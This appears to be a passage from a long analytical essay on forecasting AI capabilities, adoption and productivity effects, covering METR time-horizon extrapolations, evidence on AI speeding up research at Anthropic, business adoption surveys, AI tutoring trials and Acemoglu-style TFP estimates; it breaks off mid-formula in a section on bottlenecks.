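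The researchers also asked the economists about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 per cent in January 2025, and the economists expected it to fall to 61 per cent in 2030 and 58.3 per cent in 2050, partly because the population is ageing. With rapid AI progress, they expected about 59 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios and estimate that rapid progress would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050. These forecasts are medians, and they are very uncertain. The economists' pooled answers for rapid progress gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050.

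Experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would still leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

The sample is a weakness, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, about 3 per cent, finished the survey. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to under-represented regions and levels of experience, which changed the results little, but such weighting cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI among those who responded.

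The scenarios also assume that different abilities advance roughly together, and by late 2026 they hadn't. Claude Fable 5.2 can write a good research paper, which is more than the slow scenario requires, but language models controlling a simulated robot could hardly load a dish rack. Anyone who has to choose one scenario to describe these mixed results must first decide how much weight to give physical tasks.

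### How wording moves the dates

Karger and colleagues asked people which scenario a panel of experts would later choose as the best match. Answers to such questions are easy to misreport. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a three-year panel survey on AI, the institute had to revise its results after an error over this kind of framing. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a fifth of the panel to disagree should answer 80 per cent if asked how much of the panel will choose "moderate", but 100 per cent if asked how likely moderate progress is.

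The wording of a survey question can also change the forecast date by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in 2024. The median date for AI outperforming people at all tasks was 2047, but when the team asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the combined answer was 2116. A machine that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation, so the 69-year gap seems to come mostly from the wording. Respondents may have pictured coding and translation when asked about tasks, but nurses and judges when asked about occupations.

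In an earlier round of the same survey, people gave later dates when asked how likely the event was by a given year than when asked in which year it would reach a given probability, such as 50 per cent. The 2023 responses are also old for this field, because they predate models that reason at length before answering.

### Extending a trend

An extrapolation needs a starting level, a target and a rate of growth. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time to reach a target is

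T = d × log₂(target / start)

Suppose the 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 125 times as long, so reaching it takes about seven doublings. That would take 2.3 years if the horizon doubles every four months, or 4.1 years if it doubles every seven months.

A company might want 99 per cent success on such a task. If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, as in Ord's model, reaching that target would take about six more doublings. The total would then be 13 doublings, which would take 4.4 years at the faster pace and 7.6 at the slower one.

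METR's latest results give a higher starting level, about a working week, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, according to Faisal. If the success rate is 50 per cent and a week is 40 hours, the same calculation from November 2026 gives these dates for 2,000-hour tasks:

| Doubling time | 50% success | 99% success, constant failure rate | 99% success, failure rate that falls during a task |
|---|---|---|---|
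| 3.6 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Late 2031 |
| 7 months | Early 2030 | Late 2033 | Early 2036 |

The last column uses κ = 0.6, at the low end of Hamilton's range for the best models. With that value, going from 50 to 99 per cent takes about ten doublings instead of six.

The earliest and latest dates are almost eight years apart entirely because of different assumptions about growth and reliability. A 2,000-hour task is harder than a year of ordinary work, because METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks.

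### How far the trend can be trusted

The growth rate METR finds depends on which years and tasks it includes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The figure from 2023 was 165 days before METR changed its set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. The change of tasks therefore cuts about six months from the projected time for the horizon to grow from 40 to 2,000 hours, with no change in the models.

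Nobody can tell from the curve alone when growth will slow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, and at that stage small changes in the data can greatly change the estimate of its ceiling. Forecasters therefore need a reason other than the shape of the curve to predict a slowdown.

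*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January figures, estimated that the time horizon had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. METR's November results show the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year, so they show no slowdown yet.

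Even careful forecasters who used the trend have been too cautious. Early in 2026 Cotra predicted a 50 per cent horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was above what the long-run trend implied. She gave a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and the November figure is around 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

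A more serious objection is that the starting level may be wrong for ordinary work. Naam found a 33-fold gap between extrapolations from METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal work. That is about five doublings, or only 18 months at the current pace if both horizons grow equally fast. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow roughly the same trend as the 50 per cent horizon, because the 80 per cent horizon has done so. But Naam finds that the 80 per cent horizon for OpenAI's work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

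Agents at OpenAI did improve quickly when measured at lower success rates. By OpenAI's estimates, they completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The length of task they could handle at that level of success therefore more than doubled in seven months. If Naam is right about the 80 per cent horizon, AI at OpenAI is gaining capability faster than reliability, and the table's dates for 99 per cent success are too early for ordinary work. This conclusion rests on a few months of data from one company, but it fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that accuracy has risen much faster than reliability.

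### One number for many abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. According to Naam, about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure. The agreement is encouraging, but both measures come from tasks with clear answers.

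Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody knows whether one point on an index of AI capability always represents the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. Suppose a company's best models score 100, 110 and 130 in successive years, so that progress seems to have doubled in speed. Another index could rank the same models in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, which would show no acceleration. Hours of human work have a fixed meaning, but the objection still partly applies to them because a doubling isn't equally hard at every length.

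The index is also a poor measure of brittleness. A model that always succeeds at half the tasks can get the same average score as one that succeeds half the time at every task. A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on tasks like those in the benchmarks, without making it better at handling an unfamiliar invoice.

### Modelling AI that improves AI

If AI speeds up AI research, forecasts that extend past trends will underestimate how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, models this feedback. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI first takes over coding, then acquires research taste (the ability to judge which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself faster and faster in an intelligence explosion.

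The AI Futures Project says the main input to its original model was METR's time horizon, so the model isn't independent of the trend in that measure. The group used the time horizon to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, developers would need to build an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model gives probable dates for this and later milestones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

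Whether the last stage happens depends on a race between AI's growing ability and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a very simple model, R is the total amount of research done so far and AI's ability to do research is R^r. If AI does all the research, then

dR/dt = R^r

and each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. With r at 1.5, each takes 29 per cent less time, so if the first takes a year, the model fits infinitely many into three and a half years. Something would stop the process long before that, such as a shortage of chips, but nothing in the equation shows when. A forecaster who thinks r is slightly above 1 and one who thinks it is slightly below will therefore predict very different 2030s from almost the same evidence.

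Until AI does all the research, the parts that it can't speed up limit the pace. If coding is a share c of the work and AI makes it k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − c) + c/k]

When coding is half the work, making it 12 times faster speeds up research by only about 1.8 times, and even instant coding could at most double the pace. Kwa, a researcher at METR, assumed a strict bottleneck of this kind to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. Staff can partly avoid this limit by changing how they work, for instance by running more small experiments instead of thinking longer about a few large ones.

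### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, growth was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR very tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Most of that help came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

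This uncertainty can shift forecast dates by years. A milestone that is four years away at the old pace would be about 37 months away at 1.3 times that pace, and 16 months away at three times. If the pace is now twice the old one and keeps doubling every year, the milestone is 15 months away. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates dramatically.

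METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Mowshowitz also writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

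But outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing it would risk giving competitors a road map. The acceleration is also much clearer when the data include unreleased models. Mowshowitz grants that someone using only public models could argue that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

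The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Both claims can be true if the extra money went on staff, data or computers for experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, in which case the whole field has accelerated less than Anthropic has.

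Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. Those who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Both figures could still be roughly right if the twelvefold gain applied to only about half of research work.

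METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that AI is becoming less brittle. METR warns that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's update two weeks later included work that requires judgement. When Kinniment and colleagues had models design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

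### Forecasts in November 2026

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update changed little. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028.

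The group's main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Its forecast therefore depends on the speed-up growing as AI moves from coding to judging which research is worth doing. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident of this. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so his forecast depends on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. Parts of AI research do resemble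 it, since a developer can see within days whether a new method lowers the pretraining loss. But it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

OpenAI's experience suggests that AI isn't always better at work a computer can check. From August to October, its agents succeeded at an estimated 69 per cent of communication tasks and 58 per cent of analysis tasks, but only 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. A computer can check much of the code in such infrastructure, so large, messy systems seem to be hard for AI even when their parts are easy to test.

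Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median date of 2040, and about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. A median of 2040 makes sense only if faster AI research doesn't quickly lead to machines that can do everything else. Slow progress on robot hands is one plausible reason it might not. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also pointed to regulation and physical limits in their 2024 review of the arguments for explosive economic growth, which Karger and colleagues cite.

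The disagreement is smaller than a comparison of 2027 with 2040 suggests, because the dates refer to different events. An AI could replace the best AI researchers and still be unable to do manual jobs such as fixing a tap. The forecasts are more comparable on whether AI will beat human experts within the next few years. Erdil gives this a 20 per cent chance, which is well below the AI Futures Project's range but still substantial. Mowshowitz is somewhere between them, giving a little under a 50 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

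There is now good evidence of faster progress on well-specified work. The case for the earliest dates depends on that progress extending to work that requires judgement, where METR's first results were poor. If AI does nearly all the coding and runs most of the experiments at a leading company by the end of 2027, but progress there is still only two or three times the old pace, that will be strong evidence for the kind of bottlenecks Kwa describes and for dates closer to Erdil's.

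## How fast organisations and people take up AI

Even if AI can do the work of the best researchers by 2028, a dental practice or a town council won't benefit until somebody there buys it, learns to use it and changes how the place runs. Economists call this adoption. AI is spreading very fast when they measure whether people use it, but its spread looks much slower when they measure how often people use it and for what.

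### The adoption curve

The share of people or firms that use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / [1 + e^(−r(t − m))]

Here A(t) is the share using the technology at time t, K is the share that will ever use it, m is the date when half of those have started, and r sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is

r × A × (1 − A/K)

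so it depends on how many users there are for others to learn from, and on how many potential users are left. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

Early adoption figures are a poor guide to later adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 7.7 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2021 and 20 per cent did in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. If every business will eventually use AI, the logistic growth rate r is about 0.27, and the share reaches half in 2030 and nine in ten in 2038. But the share rose by 6.5 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 alone. At that pace r is about 0.47, and the share reaches half in 2028 and nine in ten in 2033. If only half of businesses ever find a use for AI, a logistic curve that levels off at 50 per cent fits the 2021 and 2025 figures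 equally well.

Cost affects how fast a technology spreads and how far. In the 1980s people had to buy a personal computer to use one at home, while almost anyone can now try a chatbot free. A technology may also need other changes, such as new procedures and training, which often cost more than the technology itself. Firms learn from others that have succeeded, but more slowly when those firms keep their methods secret. Regulation and liability can stop some uses. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, no AI system can prescribe alone, and a firm that has to pay for its AI's mistakes will want someone to check the work.

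### Electric motors in old factories

Factory electrification is the standard example of a long delay. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most industries use it and it prompts further inventions. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to become visible, according to the economic historian Paul David. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* summarises his work.

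In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand wherever the shafts ran. Owners who switched to electricity often only replaced the engine with a big electric motor, which gained them little. The large gains came after they gave machines their own motors and arranged them on production lines in the order of the work. This required new layouts, new ways of controlling the process, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training. Firms had to discover these changes by trial and error, in one industry after another.

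A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form and approval is like a factory that has replaced only its engine. Rewriting procedures costs less than rebuilding a factory, but somebody still has to work out the new ones, and a manager whose department would shrink has little reason to help.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

Stanford HAI reports that generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code, reached 53 per cent of the population within three years of ChatGPT's release. Personal computers and the internet took longer to get that far. It also reports that 88 per cent of organisations use some form of AI. Yet the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that only 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses did. These figures are compatible because they count different things:

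| Group | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 64 (generative AI) | 2025 | 53% |
| Americans, by Microsoft's estimate | Late 2025 | 28.3% |
| Americans using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Organisations in McKinsey's survey | 2025 | 88% |
| US businesses | December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| US businesses, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
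| EU businesses with at least ten employees | 2025 | 20% |

The 53 per cent figure comes from a survey of Americans, so it doesn't describe the world as a whole. Microsoft estimates about half that rate for the United States and ranks it 24th, well behind Singapore and France.

The 88 per cent figure comes from people who answered a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which counts an organisation as using AI if it does so in even one business function. The Census Bureau uses a nationally representative sample and gives a firm with three employees the same weight as one with 30,000. It also asks only about the previous two weeks, according to Poleg, who charts the results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment. If one firm with 73 employees uses AI and nine firms with three employees each do not,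 adoption is 10 per cent by firm and 73 per cent by employment.

Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people use generative AI for work. One likely reason is that an employee can use a chatbot without telling anyone, so the employer may honestly answer that the firm doesn't use AI.

Comparisons over time are also difficult because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write advertisements now counts as a user. Adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year before the change, according to Allen. Under the new wording, it rose from about 18 per cent at the end of 2025 to just over 21 per cent in the second quarter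 of 2026. TechInformed reports that this was close to what firms had expected six months earlier.

Access to the software can't explain most of the differences in how widely businesses use AI within Europe. Businesses in Denmark and Romania can buy much the same AI products, but 42 per cent of Danish businesses use AI, compared with 5.2 per cent of Romanian ones.

### Any use, frequent use and unsupervised use

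Most of these surveys count someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as someone who works with it all day. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week. The share is probably higher now, because the estimate is more than two years old and predates agents that can do long tasks. Still, comparing AI with personal computers by number of users alone makes AI's spread look faster than comparing them by hours of use would.

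Agents were far less common than chatbots in McKinsey's 2025 survey. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10 per cent of respondents said their organisation used agents at scale. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two thirds reported no use. Technology companies were ahead, with 24 per cent using agents at scale in software engineering.

There is no good figure for how often people rely on AI without checking its work. The closest comes from Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude, which Stanford HAI summarises. The share of conversations in which people told the model to complete a task by itself rose from 41 per cent in January 2025 to 49 per cent in August, then fell to 45 per cent in November. But these people may still have checked the results, for example by reading a delegated report before sending it.

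### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument that adoption will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect AI to change the economy profoundly. Their argument has four main premises:

1. AI affects the economy only when people use it. Researchers may invent a better method overnight, but companies then have to build products with it, and customers have to change how they work.
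2. Safety-critical uses spread slowly because nobody can foresee every way a complex model might fail. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Regulators often enforce this caution, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.
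3. Other uses can spread only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, as with electricity.
4. Developers can't speed up learning from experience when mistakes are costly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took over two decades, because each round of testing on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the last. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each industry or even each company.

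If these premises hold, faster progress in the laboratory won't bring equally fast change outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true however quickly AI methods improve.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Epic's sepsis model, one of the main examples, did much worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests, yet hundreds of hospitals had installed it. This is a reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but it isn't evidence that they do. The use of old statistical methods may also have another explanation, since complex models may not predict reoffending much better than simple ones.

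The fourth premise is stronger, and the rest of the sepsis case supports it. About four years passed between Epic's release of an improved model and the publication of a test of it at four health systems. Each system had adjusted the model to its own patients before the test.

### Software that fits into existing work

The main reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis alarm had to hold meetings, pay a supplier and train its staff, whereas a doctor can get a language model's opinion by typing in a question. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per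 cent in a year. In its view, AI fits easily into existing work because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

Software agents strengthen this argument. An agent can use the same screens and files as an employee, so a company does not have to rebuild its systems first. The agent can also read a new procedure in seconds. When a developer fixes a fault in a model, the fix can reach every customer within days, whereas factory owners had to learn about production lines one factory at a time.

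The two sides are partly talking about different uses of AI. The AI Futures Project describes doctors who write a treatment plan and ask a model whether they have missed anything. The doctor still decides, so this use can spread without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with decisions that AI would make itself, which institutions control much more tightly.

The survey figures don't settle the matter either. If agents are easy to install, slow institutions may explain their low use in 2025. But the best agent on the Remote Labor Index that October completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects, so many companies may have sensibly decided that agents weren't worth using. A fairer test will be how many companies adopt the much better models of late 2026 over the next year or two.

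The AI Futures Project also argues that a few adopters matter more than the rest, above all the AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own models. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic supports this. Faster research makes better AI likely to arrive sooner, but a clinic must still decide what to do with it. The AI Futures Project also accepts that factories and robots face more obstacles than office software.

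### Trust in stages

Medicine has some of the clearest examples of the gap between what AI can do and what people let it do. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, of the company's system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

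The emergency result matters more for everyday care, because most patients don't have the kind of unusual disease that journals write about. But real patients forget symptoms, miss appointments and get worse while they wait for results. Before a hospital let such a system work alone, it would also need to know how much harm the wrong diagnoses did and who was responsible for them.

On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in Utah that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly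 200 common medications, which is less risky because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

These steps can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If reviewers find no wrong prescriptions among the first 100 patients, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3 per cent. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the first 500. Checking 500 patients may be enough for acne creams, but it would be far too few for heart drugs.

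The Utah pilot supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that institutions set the pace in safety-critical work, but it doesn't necessarily show that the pace is slow. Its stages depend on the number of patients, so a busy service could pass the 500th patient within weeks. Where cases are common and mistakes show up quickly, an institution can extend its trust in AI much faster than Waymo could expand its service area. The institution would still have to repeat the process for each new kind of treatment.

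### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools don't need a regulator's approval for each stage, but students given an AI tutor may not use it or learn from it. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used the company's AI tutor in two mathematics lessons a week for eight weeks. They set the goals, had students work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a class discussion. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that estimate. Google was testing its own product, though an outside organisation wrote the tests. Students who were already good at mathematics gained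 most. By the trial's estimates, a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

In Tennessee, students in 18 middle schools could open an AI tutor called Khanmigo with one click while practising mathematics on Khan Academy, an online learning platform. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the platform achieves without AI. Nearly all the students (96 per cent) tried the tutor, so a survey that counted any use would show almost complete adoption. But the typical student ignored it on two thirds of practice days, and only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

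In the third trial, at the University of Maryland, some of 30 instructors, chosen at random, offered students a study assistant. Only about 15 per cent of the students with access used it, mostly to ask for answers, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that among students taking the same courses, those with access finished 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Across all students, the drop was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant.

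The assistant probably didn't cause all of the 4.12-point drop. If it harmed only the students who used it, it would have had to lower their scores by about 28 points each to explain the whole drop. Differences between the instructors may account for some of it, since only 30 were randomised. Instructors or students may also have behaved differently because the assistant was available. The trial is better evidence that students ignored the assistant than that it made them learn less.

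A larger trial suggests that universities can do better. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses, such as practice tutors and role-play with simulated clients. Scores in supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the instructors' freedom to design the tools, but the trial did not compare these tools with a standard one. The instructors had also volunteered and received technical help, so a university that simply told all its staff to build AI tutors might see smaller gains.

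Results were better where teachers had planned what students would do with the AI, the classroom equivalent of rearranging the factory, but the trials differed in too many other ways to prove that planning was the cause. In January 2026, before the last term of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default. It has since redesigned its platform so that the tutor starts automatically during practice, because students weren't asking for help on their own. The redesign reached schools after the trial ended, so the trial didn't test it.

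## How wider use of AI affects output and growth

A fifth of businesses use AI, but its effect on economic output also depends on how much of their work they do with it and how much it saves them each time. Economists usually express this effect as a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects AI to raise American TFP by less than 1 per cent over ten years, while some people who run AI companies expect the whole economy to grow by more than 10 per cent every year.

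### Adding up the savings

The simplest method treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reading invoices, driving lorries and setting broken bones. Let wᵢ be the share of the economy's total costs that goes on task i, and suppose AI cuts the cost of that task by a fraction cᵢ. The cost of producing everything as before then falls by

Σ wᵢcᵢ

An economy that can make the same things with 1 per cent less labour and capital can make about 1 per cent more with what it has, so this sum is also the gain in TFP. If AI affects a share S of the tasks, measured by cost, and the average saving on them is c, then

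TFP gain ≈ S × c

This is a version of Hulten's theorem. It assumes competitive markets and leaves out the effects of firms rearranging their work around the cheaper tasks. Those effects matter little as long as the savings are small.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, built each half of the formula from two numbers. An earlier study had found that AI could do or help with about 20 per cent of American job tasks. Another had found that automation would pay within ten years in about 23 per cent of suitable cases. Multiplying the two gives S = 4.6 per cent. In experiments with early AI tools, labour costs fell by about 27 per cent on average, and labour makes up 53.5 per cent of the cost of the affected tasks, so c = 14.4 per cent. The gain is therefore

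0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent over ten years. The gain in GDP is somewhat larger, at 1.1 to 1.6 per cent according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because firms also invest in more equipment. Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent may be too high. The experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and allowing for harder ones lowers his estimate to about half a per cent.

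Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
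| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Exposure explains more of the gap than any other factor, though less than half of it. If Acemoglu kept his other inputs but assumed that AI could affect 60 per cent of tasks, his estimate would rise to 2 per cent. Changing only the share worth automating would raise it to 1.4 per cent, and changing only the saving would raise it to 1 per cent.

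Acemoglu's inputs look dated. The 20 per cent figure is from 2023, before agents could do long tasks, and the 23 per cent figure is from a study of computer vision, not the language models that most offices now use. Estimates by economists at the Anthropic Institute imply that in mid-2026 American workers and firms were already using AI for about 1.4 per cent of the economy's tasks. That is roughly 30 per cent of the level Acemoglu assumed for the end of the decade, though the definitions differ a little. His total could still be right if the savings on each task are smaller than in the experiments, for instance because someone has to check the output.

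Another objection, in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that the method leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. The formula counts only existing tasks that become cheaper, so a new drug or a new kind of product adds nothing. Acemoglu may take larger effects seriously, although he didn't change his estimate when he signed a letter about them in July 2026. The letter, also signed by more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, called for research before AI brings a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

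Most other published estimates lie between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. Aghion and Bunel's other method, a comparison with earlier technological revolutions, gives 0.8 to 1.3 points. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) adds up projections for 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 points to TFP growth. An earlier OECD paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, put the figure at 0.25 to 0.6. According to e15's *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.8 points to global growth in the medium term, depending on how fast people adopt it and how much they invest. A gain near the top of these ranges would be large for rich countries that now grow by about 2 per cent a year.

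### Bottlenecks

Adding up the savings on each task stops working when the gains are large, because tasks depend on one another. Even if plans and permits took no time, a builder would still have to lay the bricks. Economists describe this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of one task raises its relative use by only about 5 per cent.

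Suppose half of the economy's tasks have output A and the other half have output B, with both equal to 1 at the start. A standard formula for total output is

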